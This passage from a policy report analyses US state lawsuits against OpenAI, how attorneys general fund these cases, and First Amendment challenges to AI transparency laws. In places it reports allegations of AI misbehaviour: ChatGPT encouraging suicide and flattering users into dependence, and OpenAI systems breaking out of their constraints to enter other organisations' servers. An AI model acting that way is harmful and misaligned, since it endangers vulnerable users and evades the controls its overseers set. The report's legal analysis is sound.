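| Arizona | Kris Mayes (D) | Maricopa County | Yes | Yes |
| Arkansas | Tim Griffin (R) | Faulkner County | Yes | No |
| Idaho | Raúl Labrador (R) | Ada County | Yes | Yes |
| Iowa | Brenna Bird (R) | Polk County | Yes | No |
| Kansas | Kris Kobach (R) | Shawnee County | No | Yes |
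| Montana | Austin Knudsen (R) | Lewis and Clark County | No | No |
| Nebraska | Mike Hilgers (R) | Buffalo County | Yes | No |
| West Virginia | JB McCuskey (R) | Mason County | Yes | No |

The main claim in each suit is that OpenAI told the public, and parents especially, that ChatGPT was safe when the company knew otherwise. The states allege that the chatbot encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. They argue that OpenAI designed it to flatter users and imitate human emotion so that people would become dependent on it. Some states, including Montana, also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. The suits include a public nuisance claim as well, according to Stanciuc's *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (2026).

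The states have also asked the courts to prohibit OpenAI from building self-improving models unless the company can guarantee that the models are aligned with human values, a request that has little to do with children. Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", as quoted in the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

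Oregon's Democratic attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued OpenAI on 17 November under the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act and for negligence, unjust enrichment and public nuisance. Oregon wants at least $2.035 billion, based on the number of children in the state who use or can access ChatGPT, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). Rayfield said no particular incident in Oregon had led to the case, KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reported.

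Paxton has also sued OpenAI and Altman under Texas's ban on deceptive trade practices. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* describes claims much like those of the other states. Coverage of Oregon's suit didn't list Texas among the states that had already sued, so Paxton probably filed later.

OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched in August 2026. It also says it wants industry-wide rules. The states' lawyers argue that the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens are easy to get around. Newsroom America expects OpenAI to raise other defenses that Meta used against similar claims, including that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers and that the people harmed were already in crisis. Coverage up to early December 2026 reported no verdict or settlement in any of these cases.

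### Why both parties bring them

Chatbot cases have victims the public can recognise. Oregon's complaint includes the death of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His family had already sued. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more private suits against OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides. The NBC station in San Francisco covered one of these suits and, on the same day, showed grieving parents meeting Bonta, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI hit with 7 new tort lawsuits 4 involving suicides* (2025). Parents can describe their loss at a press conference and at trial, while the most likely witness in a case over a skipped safety test is an employee who can only describe a missing document.

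States also use material from private suits and outside groups. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, gave ChatGPT for Teens more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. Oregon quotes the group's finding that the chatbot offered no help of any kind in 25% of them. The Midas Project similarly compared OpenAI's framework with the company's system cards, but a lawyer can explain a missing hotline number to a jury much more easily than a missing risk tier.

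Attorneys general also know this law well, having spent decades proving that companies misled consumers. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for claiming that its platforms were safe for children, and in August 2026 a judge added $567 million in further relief. That month Meta also agreed to a settlement worth up to $18 billion with nearly every other state. Newsroom America calls the New Mexico case the template for the suits against OpenAI.

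States can expect far larger payments under consumer law than under SB 53. Oregon's minimum demand equals the maximum penalty for 2,035 violations of SB 53. Consumer law also lets a state ask a court to order changes to the product. Both advantages fit Provost's findings about which cases attract attorneys general.

A frontier safety case would be simpler in one respect, because the state would not have to prove that the AI contributed to a harm. This is one of the hardest things to prove in a negligence or nuisance case over ChatGPT, since OpenAI can answer that the user was already suicidal or planning an attack. Under SB 53, California would only have to show that a company departed from its own framework. But a case without a victim is harder to sell to voters.

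Voter support is harder to document as a motive than money or law. Rayfield's decision to sue without a local incident suggests that he expected Oregonians to approve, and he announced a wider initiative on children's safety at the same time. The October filings came twenty days before an election in which six of the eight states were choosing an attorney general, and Rayfield sued two weeks after it. Oregon had elected its attorney general in 2024, as had the other two October states, Montana and West Virginia. The timing is consistent with an electoral motive, but one legal team prepared all eight suits, and the Meta settlement in August gave every state a reason to act that autumn.

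Federal policy leaves room for these cases. The December 2025 order tells the president's advisers not to propose overriding state child-safety laws in the national legislation they draft. This exemption doesn't limit the AI Litigation Task Force, but the order poses little threat to most of the claims against OpenAI, because they rest on general consumer laws rather than AI laws. SB 53 is an AI law and has no exemption.

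This may explain why Republicans filed nine of the eleven state suits. A Republican attorney general can use an old consumer law against OpenAI without defending the kind of state AI regulation that Trump opposes. Only two of the seven Republicans who sued in October had signed the November letter against preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, although Republicans from other states did sign it. Florida is a clearer case. Its House blocked Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI law because the speaker wanted to defer to Trump. The law would have given parents more control over children's use of chatbots. Uthmeier has since "emerged as a key antagonist" of AI, according to Politico (quoted in Schwartz, *Florida sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT harms kids*).

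The imbalance doesn't mean that Democrats care less about the issue. A Democrat who is still gathering evidence with 41 other states in New York's investigation has a reason to delay a separate suit.

### Competition for the same lawyers

Work on chatbots could take staff and attention away from enforcing SB 53. The best evidence is from February 2026, when Bonta's office declined to say whether it was looking into GPT-5.3-Codex. That month Bonta told Reuters he was building an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". He singled out the dangers of chatbots that have sexually explicit conversations with young people or tell them how to commit suicide. His office had also publicly confronted xAI within weeks of the Grok images drawing attention.

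California has since given Bonta's office two more laws to enforce, SB 1119 on children's use of chatbots and SB 867 on toys with chatbots in them. The office mentioned both when it announced its subpoena to OpenAI. Both are likely to bring complaints from parents, who can see what a toy told their child, whereas few people outside a frontier developer can see a breach of its safety framework.

Yet California is not among the eleven states suing over ChatGPT. Its one lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face attack, and Bonta filed it the day before Oregon sued over harm to children. If chatbot work were taking up the office's capacity, a large, technical case about AI agents should have been among the first to suffer. The diversion argument is more convincing for small breaches without victims, which compete for the office's time with parents' complaints as well as major incidents.

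### Evidence that could carry over

Chatbot cases might also prepare attorneys general for safety cases. Several states have already combined the two subjects. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, Uthmeier, asked a court to restrict ChatGPT immediately, citing both harm to minors and incidents in which OpenAI's systems had broken out of their constraints and entered other organisations' servers (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). Florida has no frontier AI law, but he raised loss of control in an existing consumer case.

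Iowa worked in the opposite order. On 3 August, more than two months before it sued over ChatGPT, Bird led fifteen states in demanding information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency* noted that all fifteen attorneys general were Republicans. Given that order, the attack itself drew Iowa to the agents, not expertise on chatbots. The states' complaints rely heavily on what OpenAI later admitted about the attack.

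Future evidence could be more useful. The eight states accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next without enough safety testing, and of breaking a promise about how much computing power it would devote to safety research. To prove this, they will need internal test results, release schedules and testimony from former employees. California would want much of the same material to show that OpenAI departed from its framework. But none of the eleven states can sue under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so they would have to share what they found with Bonta or James, and courts often restrict what the parties can do with confidential documents. The evidence would also have to cover a period when one of those laws was in force.

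New York is best placed to benefit because James's office leads the multistate investigation and will be able to enforce the RAISE Act from January 2027. From the records it obtains about ChatGPT, its lawyers could learn how OpenAI tests models, who approves releases and which internal documents to ask for. The RAISE Act doesn't cover conduct before that date, so James would need evidence of a later breach.

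Some of the expertise may leave government. Platkin, who helped lead the December letter, left office in January 2026 and now represents a ChatGPT user suing OpenAI over mental harm, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. His experience may still help states if private suits uncover records that attorneys general can use.

Children's safety has also helped protect state authority over AI in general. In November 2025, Bonta and 35 other attorneys general asked Congress not to override state AI laws, arguing that AI posed significant risks, "especially to children". The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) quotes Bonta on scams, self-harm and sexual roleplay, with no mention of catastrophic risk. If passed, the proposal could have displaced SB 53 as well as the laws on chatbots.

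The chatbot campaign has probably done more to help broad safety lawsuits than to encourage use of SB 53. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that Bonta's case over the Hugging Face attack relies on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law. The states suing over ChatGPT use the same kinds of claim. Lawyers who learn to treat a safety promise as a statement to consumers have less need for a statute that offers smaller penalties and no court orders. An SB 53 claim built on records from a chatbot case would show that the chatbot work had carried over directly to SB 53. If California's office instead announces several cases under SB 1119 and SB 867 while complaints about safety frameworks still go unanswered, the argument that children's cases crowd out SB 53 would look much stronger.

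## Paying for large technology cases

The states suing OpenAI over ChatGPT can hope to win hundreds of millions of dollars, while the penalty for a single breach of SB 53 is at most $1 million. In either kind of case, someone has to fund the legal work, often for years before any money comes in. California and New York rely mainly on salaried staff, whom taxpayers pay whether the state wins or loses. Texas and New Mexico have hired private lawyers on contingency, who take a share of any recovery and normally get no fee if the case fails. SB 53 suits salaried lawyers much better, because a share of its penalties would be too small to attract private ones.

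### What California set aside for SB 53

The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed $1.309 billion and 6,093 positions for California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026). Legal services account for $691 million of that. The money also pays for firearms enforcement and statewide criminal databases.

According to the California State Assembly's *Hearing Agenda* (2026), the same budget included a request for eight permanent positions and $2.2 million for SB 53, including $250,000 for outside consultants. The $2.2 million is about 0.3% of the legal services budget. The Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* included the request unchanged.

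The eight positions include support staff as well as lawyers. The department's first cost estimate covered attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The department also said it couldn't absorb the work without new money. At that stage, the bill would have sent incident reports and summaries of outside audits to the attorney general and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Legislators later moved incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. The estimate barely changed, so the office got roughly the staff it had wanted for a larger job, though it could now win much less in court.

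The money also came late, since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the request covered the fiscal year that began on 1 July. The office therefore probably had no dedicated SB 53 staff in February, when the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex. This makes it more plausible that the office was silent then because it lacked staff.

The department received far more money for other work. In the year to June 2025, it spent about $20.4 million and 92,212 hours on matters arising from the Trump administration, and the governor proposed another $10 million a year for them. Eichelberger (2026) reported that in May 2026 the department also asked for antitrust staff, starting with 16 positions at $4.1 million and rising to 34 positions at $8.6 million the following year. California will pay for large teams of salaried lawyers when it considers the cases important enough.

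### The AI oversight program

Bonta had begun hiring for AI work before SB 53 took effect. In November 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that he planned to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In a February 2026 Reuters interview carried by The Standard, he said his AI oversight program was "beefing up" the office's in-house expertise.

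The program seems to be a name for staff whom the legislature funds one law at a time. April's budget papers include the SB 53 positions and a separate request for four more to enforce AB 853, which requires companies to disclose when AI has made or altered content. In that request, the department said it lacked the legal and technical resources to detect violations at the scale required.

Legislators have also considered requiring a program by law. SB 69 would have the department designate a team for AI law and policy, build its expertise, and report to the legislature each year from 2027, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025). A bill of this kind was still pending in February 2026.

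The department expected to pay computer scientists $500 to $1,000 an hour or more as outside experts for a law on social media warning labels. At those rates, SB 53's $250,000 would buy 250 to 500 hours a year. Those hours are probably enough to check whether a company assigned a risk tier, but a contested trial over tests of a model's autonomy could use them up quickly.

### Where the penalties go

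When California's attorney general wins penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, the state's general consumer law, half goes to the county where the court entered judgment and half to the state. Both must spend the money on enforcing consumer protection laws. California's 2025–26 budget drew $51.3 million for the department from the Unfair Competition Law Fund, which pays for the four AB 853 positions.

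Funding for the SB 53 positions comes from the General Fund, which also pays for schools and health care and faces several years of deficits. SB 53 doesn't reserve its penalties for enforcement, so they would ordinarily go into the same fund. Winning an SB 53 case therefore doesn't help pay for the next one, while winning a consumer case does. This gives the office a modest financial reason to use the older consumer law even where both laws apply.

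New York's attorney general has a smaller budget than California's, a few hundred million dollars a year, partly because the office has fewer policing duties. The RAISE Act sets aside no money for the attorney general's lawsuits, since New York appropriates money through separate budget bills. The Department of Financial Services, which will house the new AI office, normally charges the industries it supervises for the cost of supervision. The attorney general has no similar funding for RAISE Act cases, and any penalties would generally go to the state's general fund.

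New York can share the cost of its ChatGPT investigation with the other states in the coalition, but not the cost of a RAISE Act case, because no other state can sue under the act.

### What Texas paid

Texas's suit against Meta, its first case under its biometric privacy law, shows how much private lawyers can earn from a technology case. An investigation by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica found that the law firm Keller Postman's contract entitled it to the lesser of 11% of the settlement or four times its lawyers' usual hourly charges. Those lawyers usually charged up to $945 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *Two Law Firms Set to Gain $300 Million*, so four times the top rate was $3,780 an hour.

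The settlement was $1.4 billion, and 11% of it would have been $154 million. The hourly formula gave a lower figure, so Keller Postman charged that. Bloomberg Law's *Keller Postman, McKool Smith Bill Texas $136 Million in Meta Win* (2024) reported the bills from both firms, and Bloomberg Law's *Norton Rose Fulbright Bills Texas $156 Million in Google Win* (2026) gave the figure for the state's later privacy settlement with Google:

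| Settlement | Amount | Outside firm | Billed | Share of settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | $1.4 billion | Keller Postman | $93.4 million, plus $3.3 million in expenses | 6.7% |
| Meta, 2024 | $1.4 billion | McKool Smith | $42.6 million | 3.0% |
| Google, 2025 | $1.375 billion | Norton Rose Fulbright | $156.5 million | 11.4% |

Keller Postman worked about 28,000 hours on the Meta case, which makes its average fee about $3,300 an hour. McKool Smith worked about half as many hours. California spent an average of $221 an hour on its cases about the Trump administration, and at that rate the two firms' 42,000 hours would have cost about $9.3 million. Texas paid nearly fifteen times as much. But the firms bore the risk of losing, and it is unclear whether Texas would have brought the case without them.

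The timing suggests that Texas might not have sued Meta without contingency fees. John Cornyn, attorney general when the biometric law took effect, told the Tribune that he never hired outside lawyers. Greg Abbott appears to have hired them rarely, and available records from his time show only hourly or free work. Paxton signed no contingency-fee contracts until 2020, when his office was also losing senior lawyers who had reported him to the FBI. He signed Keller Postman's Meta contract about a year later, and the state's first biometric case followed. The Illinois settlement probably mattered more than the fee arrangement, but contingency fees let Texas bring a huge case without first finding the staff for it.

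New Mexico hired a private firm, Motley Rice, to help try its children's safety case against Meta. If the state's contract capped the fee at 11%, as Texas's did, the firm could receive up to $41 million from the jury's $375 million in penalties alone.

Few large states rely on contingency-fee contracts as Texas does. Between 2015 and 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's office approved 13, Pennsylvania's attorney general signed one, and the attorneys general of California and New York signed none.

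### Limits on contingency fees

A lawyer who sues on the public's behalf is supposed to consider more than the size of the award. The fairest outcome may be a change in conduct, a small penalty or no case at all, but a lawyer who earns a share of the award has a financial incentive to overlook those options.

The California Supreme Court acted on this concern in *People ex rel. Clancy v. Superior Court* (1985), when it disqualified a private lawyer whom the city of Corona had hired to close an adult bookstore as a public nuisance. The city had agreed to pay him $60 an hour if he won and $30 if he lost.

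The California Supreme Court relaxed its restrictions on contingency fees in public nuisance cases in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010). A group of California cities and counties was suing lead-paint manufacturers, with private firms working for a share of any recovery. The court allowed the arrangement as long as the governments' own lawyers kept control of the case, could veto the private firms' decisions, and alone decided whether to settle. The manufacturers also had to be free to contact the government lawyers directly. The case eventually settled for $305 million.

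The court distinguished the two cases partly by what the defendants stood to lose. The bookstore faced closure, and its right to sell books was at stake. The paint companies had stopped selling lead paint long ago, so the suit didn't threaten a continuing business or anyone's speech. A nuisance suit asking a judge to withdraw an AI model from the market would be more like the bookstore case, and so might a suit over a company's statements about safety. An AI developer could therefore argue that *Santa Clara* doesn't permit contingency fees in either suit, though no California court has decided the question.

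*Santa Clara* concerned nuisance suits. In *American Bankers Management Company v. Heryford*, a California district attorney had hired private firms on contingency to seek penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. A federal appeals court held in 2018 that this didn't violate the defendant's right to due process.

Other states limit the fees or how attorneys general choose firms. Louisiana's supreme court held in 1997 that the state's attorney general couldn't agree to contingency fees without the legislature's approval. Florida requires its attorney general to explain in writing why a contingency-fee contract is necessary, puts most of these contracts out to competitive bidding and caps the fee at $50 million. Texas has no cap and doesn't require bids. Its attorney general must certify to legislators that in-house or hourly lawyers couldn't do the work, but the legislators can't challenge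 that finding.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is favouritism. Zina Bash, Keller Postman's lead lawyer on the Meta case, had been a senior adviser to Paxton. Tony Buzbee, who defended Paxton at his impeachment trial, won a contract for a case against three investment firms. Norton Rose Fulbright's lead lawyer on the Google cases gave Paxton's campaign $5,000 three times, twice within 16 days of signing a contract with the state. None of this proves favouritism. Buzbee said he believed other firms had interviewed for his contract, and that it wasn't a good deal for him because he had to pay large expenses up front. But without bids, outsiders can't tell whether another firm would have charged less.

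Critics also say that private lawyers care too much about money. Darren McCarty, a former head of civil litigation under Paxton, argued that their pay gives them a reason to prioritize the money in a settlement over terms that change a company's conduct. The Google settlement fits his argument, since the company said the deal would place no new restrictions on its practices. In contrast, Oregon and Nebraska led 40 states to a smaller settlement with Google in 2022 that required new privacy disclosures and limited how the company could share location data. The comparison isn't conclusive, because companies often accept restrictions more readily when they pay less.

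Paxton replied that technology companies have "practically unlimited resources" and would overwhelm most government legal teams. His office said that contingency-fee cases had brought in more than $2 billion. Chris Toth, a former executive director of the National Association of Attorneys General, answered that large states should have their own lawyers for such work. The Texas office has more than 700 lawyers.

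Toth's argument is stronger for California than for a small state. But neither a large staff nor a plaintiffs' firm necessarily includes anyone who can judge whether a developer tested a model properly, so a frontier AI case would need outside experts.

### A worked example

Suppose California assigned eight lawyers to a single SB 53 case for a year. The example depends on these assumptions:

| Item | Assumption | Basis |
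|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Eight, full time for one year | Same number as the SB 53 positions, though not all of those are lawyers |
| Hours | 1,800 each, or 14,400 in total | Assumed working year |
| Cost per hour | $221 | $20.4 million divided by 92,212 hours, from the department's federal cases |
| Penalty | One violation at the full $1 million | SB 53's maximum |
| Chance of winning | 50% | Assumed |
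| Outside firm's fee | 20% of the penalty, or nothing if it loses | Assumed |
| Outside firm's cost | Same as the state's | Assumed, and probably too low |

The state's lawyers would cost about $3.2 million, and other figures give similar or higher results. In 2025 the department estimated that enforcing one proposed chatbot law would cost about $500,000 a year or less, including a lawyer, a secretary and $100,000 in expert fees, according to the California Legislature's *Analysis Addendum* (2025). Eight such teams, without the experts, would cost up to $3.2 million. Oregon charges its state agencies $352 an hour for a lawyer, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Billing Policy and Practices*. At that rate, a year of the lawyers' work would cost $5.1 million.

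A 50% chance of a $1 million penalty is worth $500,000, so the state would expect to spend about $2.7 million more than it recovered. It would break even only if it could win the maximum penalty for seven violations at the same odds.

An outside firm would earn $200,000 if it won and nothing if it lost. Its expected fee would be $100,000, or about $7 an hour for 14,400 hours of work, and it would expect to lose about $3.1 million. To break even, it would need a case worth about $32 million, or 32 violations at the maximum penalty.

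| | State lawyers | Outside firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the work | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Income from winning | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Expected income at 50% | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected result | Loss of $2.7 million | Loss of $3.1 million |
| Award needed to break even | $6.4 million | $32 million |

A financial loss on a case should discourage a private firm much more than the state. California funds its SB 53 staff whether or not they sue, so a case mainly takes their time away from other work. The state might also value a precedent or a change in the company's behaviour, neither of which brings a private firm any income. Contingency fees would look attractive to the state because the firm would bear nearly all the risk, but a sensible firm would refuse the work for the same reason.

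The simplest breaches would also need far less work than eight lawyers would do in a year. A case like the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers might take two lawyers three months, or 900 hours. That would cost the state about $200,000, well below the expected penalty of $500,000 for a single violation. If a court counted three violations, the expected penalty would be $1.5 million. The outside firm's expected fee would then be $300,000, or $333 an hour, still far below the $945 top rate in the Texas contracts before the multiplier.

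New York's higher penalties would help somewhat. If the same three omissions violated the RAISE Act and the second and third counted as repeat violations, the maximum penalty would be $7 million. With a 50% chance of winning that amount, a 20% fee would have an expected value of $700,000, which might interest a firm if the case were short.

A state could also pay outside lawyers by the hour or accept free help. Texas did both before 2020, and one of its later contracts for litigation against Google combined a reduced hourly rate with a possible bonus for winning. These arrangements would let a state use specialists in an SB 53 case, but hourly fees would use up the small budget that made outside help necessary.

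### How consumer law changes the sum

Consumer law sets lower penalties per violation, but a court can count enough violations to make up the difference. In the Meta case, Texas sought up to $10,000 for each violation of its general ban on deceptive trade practices, according to the law firm Vinson & Elkins.

The outside firm in the example needs an award of about $32 million to break even. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so about 12,700 violations would be enough at the maximum, or about 25,500 if a judge imposed half of it, as in the Johnson & Johnson case. A 20% share of the $302 million in penalties in that case would have been about $60 million. Even with a 50% chance of losing and earning nothing, the expected fee would be about $30 million, more than nine times the cost of the work.

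The claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT could be even larger. A 20% share of Oregon's minimum demand of $2.035 billion would be $407 million. The eight states that sued in October 2026 use the same lawyers. Contingency fees make it easy to share lawyers, but sharing them doesn't show how the states pay them.

Counting violations is harder in a frontier safety case. Millions of people use ChatGPT, but few have read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If a judge counted only the people who saw a misleading safety promise, the total might be small. The state would have a better case if the company had repeated the promise in advertising or in the product. Private lawyers would therefore find a safety case under consumer law attractive mainly when the company has made its promises to a large audience.

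Where it has, the state gains too. Even Bonta's office, which doesn't use contingency fees, has financial reasons to prefer the older law to SB 53.

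## X Corp. v. Bonta and the First Amendment risk of transparency laws

A developer facing a penalty under SB 53 could argue that the First Amendment forbids the law's disclosure requirements. If the courts agreed, California might be unable to enforce those requirements against any company. The state has already lost part of one transparency law to a First Amendment challenge. In 2024, after X Corp. sued the attorney general, a federal appeals court ruled against the main reporting duties in AB 587, a social media law. The state then conceded that those duties were unconstitutional and paid X $345,576 for its legal costs.

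### What AB 587 required

California enacted AB 587 in September 2022. It required social media companies with gross revenue of at least $100 million a year to post their terms of service and send the attorney general a report twice a year. The report had to state whether and how the company's terms defined five categories of content: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. Legislators later added the distribution of controlled substances.

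The company also had to describe its policies on each category and supply statistics, such as how many posts it had flagged and removed and how often users had viewed them. A company that left out or misrepresented required information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day. Like SB 53, the law let each company choose its own rules, so a company could report that it didn't define hate speech at all.

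X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, sued Bonta on 8 September 2023. That December a federal trial judge, William Shubb, refused to block the law while the case continued. X Corp. appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed his decision on 4 September 2024.

### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice of what not to say, so a law that forces a company to publish something can violate it just as a ban on speech can. Courts generally judge such compelled speech requirements by one of three tests, and the choice of test often decides the case.

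| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and isn't unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Non-commercial speech, when the rule depends on its content | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

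Commercial speech usually means speech that does no more than propose a transaction. In close cases, courts ask whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive.

The lenient test takes its name from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe him no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require him to disclose this. Lawyers still disagree about how far the test applies beyond advertising. A commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, argued that a rule meant to stop lawyers from deceiving clients about fees had no place in a dispute over content moderation.

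### Why the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny

Shubb had used the *Zauderer* test. He considered the reports factual because companies only had to identify their existing policies, and uncontroversial because a fact doesn't become controversial merely by concerning a controversial subject.

Judge Milan Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, wrote for the three-judge panel that the reports weren't commercial speech, because they weren't advertisements and companies had no economic motive for making them. The reports also went beyond the terms on which a company dealt with its users, because they revealed its opinion on whether to define and restrict certain kinds of speech. A company might have to disclose, for example, whether it treated posts about election fraud as misinformation.

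The state argued that AB 587 was only a transparency measure. Smith replied that the relevant question was "transparency into what?" He also rejected a broader argument that the reports were commercial speech because they could help people choose a platform. By that reasoning, he wrote, a state could make a company disclose its managers' political affiliations, since some users would want to know them.

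The panel therefore applied strict scrutiny, and the state didn't argue that the law could survive it. Smith suggested that California could have asked companies whether they moderated a category of content without making them define it, or required samples of removed posts without reasons for the removals. In a footnote, he added that the court wasn't saying such laws would be constitutional. Eric Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, objected that alternatives which might themselves be unconstitutional aren't alternatives. Goldman, a law professor, had opposed the bill from the start, so he was objecting to the court's reasoning rather than the outcome.

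The panel did not decide whether AB 587's disclosure duties that did not refer to any particular topic were constitutional. These required companies to submit the text of their terms, explain how their automated moderation systems worked and describe how they handled users' reports. The panel also distinguished Texas and Florida laws that required general information about moderation but did not mention controversial categories of content.

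### What the settlement cost

The two sides settled in early 2025, agreeing that the duties tied to the listed categories violated the First Amendment "facially and as applied to Plaintiff", meaning both in general and in X's case. In exchange for that concession and the payment, X dropped its challenge to the rest of the law, according to Goldman's *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*. The trial court entered final judgment that March, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reported. A spokesperson for Bonta's office told Courthouse News that the office would enforce the remaining requirements.

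Federal civil rights law generally entitles people who win constitutional suits against state officials to their lawyers' fees. California has paid at least one other such award, $244,399.76 in a firearms case, from its General Fund, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. X's award equals about 16% of the $2.2 million that California requested for SB 53 in 2026–27, which is noticeable for a small team, though trivial for the state.

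Losing the provisions mattered much more. After the settlement, California's law still requires companies to publish their terms, but they no longer have to tell the state how they define or police hate speech, the subject that had made the law contentious.

### New York's version survived

New York passed a nearly identical law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, in 2024. It requires reports to the state's own attorney general and carries the same maximum penalty. X sued James, arguing that the law threatened it with lawsuits and large fines unless it disclosed "highly sensitive and controversial speech" (Stempel, 2026). On 26 August 2026, Judge John Cronan of the federal trial court in Manhattan dismissed the suit.

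Judge Cronan applied the *Zauderer* test. Mondaq's *S.D.N.Y. Upholds New York’s Social Media Content Moderation Disclosure Law* explains that he read New York's law as requiring only a company's current terms, which were part of its agreement with users. He agreed that a law requiring a company's opinions about its policies, or its reasons for adopting them, would not involve commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit, however, had considered the definitions to be opinions. The conflict makes it more likely that someone will ask the Supreme Court to decide, though Cronan's ruling binds no other judge.

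New York's highest court has also shown how a narrow interpretation can protect a disclosure law. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), James appealed to the Second Circuit against an order blocking New York's Hateful Conduct Law, which concerns how social media networks handle hateful posts. The federal judges asked the state court to interpret the law because it would probably be constitutional on one reading but not on another. According to *A Narrow Reading Saves New York’s Hateful Conduct Law* (Mann and Polster, 2026), a divided state court chose the reading that would probably make it constitutional in July 2026. If a developer challenged the RAISE Act, James could ask for a similar state-court interpretation of its vaguer terms.

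### xAI's challenge to training-data disclosure

The case closest to SB 53 concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the data, whether copyright protects any of it and whether the developer bought it. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

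Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow.

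On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law. He found that the required summaries were probably commercial speech because they gave people information for choosing among AI models, according to the passages in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He applied intermediate scrutiny, so judges have now used three different tests on three broadly similar kinds of disclosure. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him faulting xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

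The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of the company and cited the court's own recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November and that Bernal had paused his proceedings to wait for the ruling. The duty to publish remains in force. The appeal will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, though the judges' choice of test would guide later cases.

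The courts' choice of standard could affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling under strict scrutiny could endanger nearly any disclosure law. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies stronger grounds to sue than the *Zauderer* test would. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* describes the institute's brief, which asks the court to apply a relaxed standard to accurate information about commercial products. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology who worked on another brief against xAI, told Transformer that he expected the courts to lean towards California.

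Even if California wins the AB 2013 case, SB 53 might still be partly vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Bernal's reasoning depends on buyers being able to use a summary of training data to choose a product. SB 53 is mainly meant to protect people who may never use the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease. A company could therefore accept that AB 2013 helps consumers but argue that SB 53 does not involve commercial speech at all.

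### How SB 53's duties would fare

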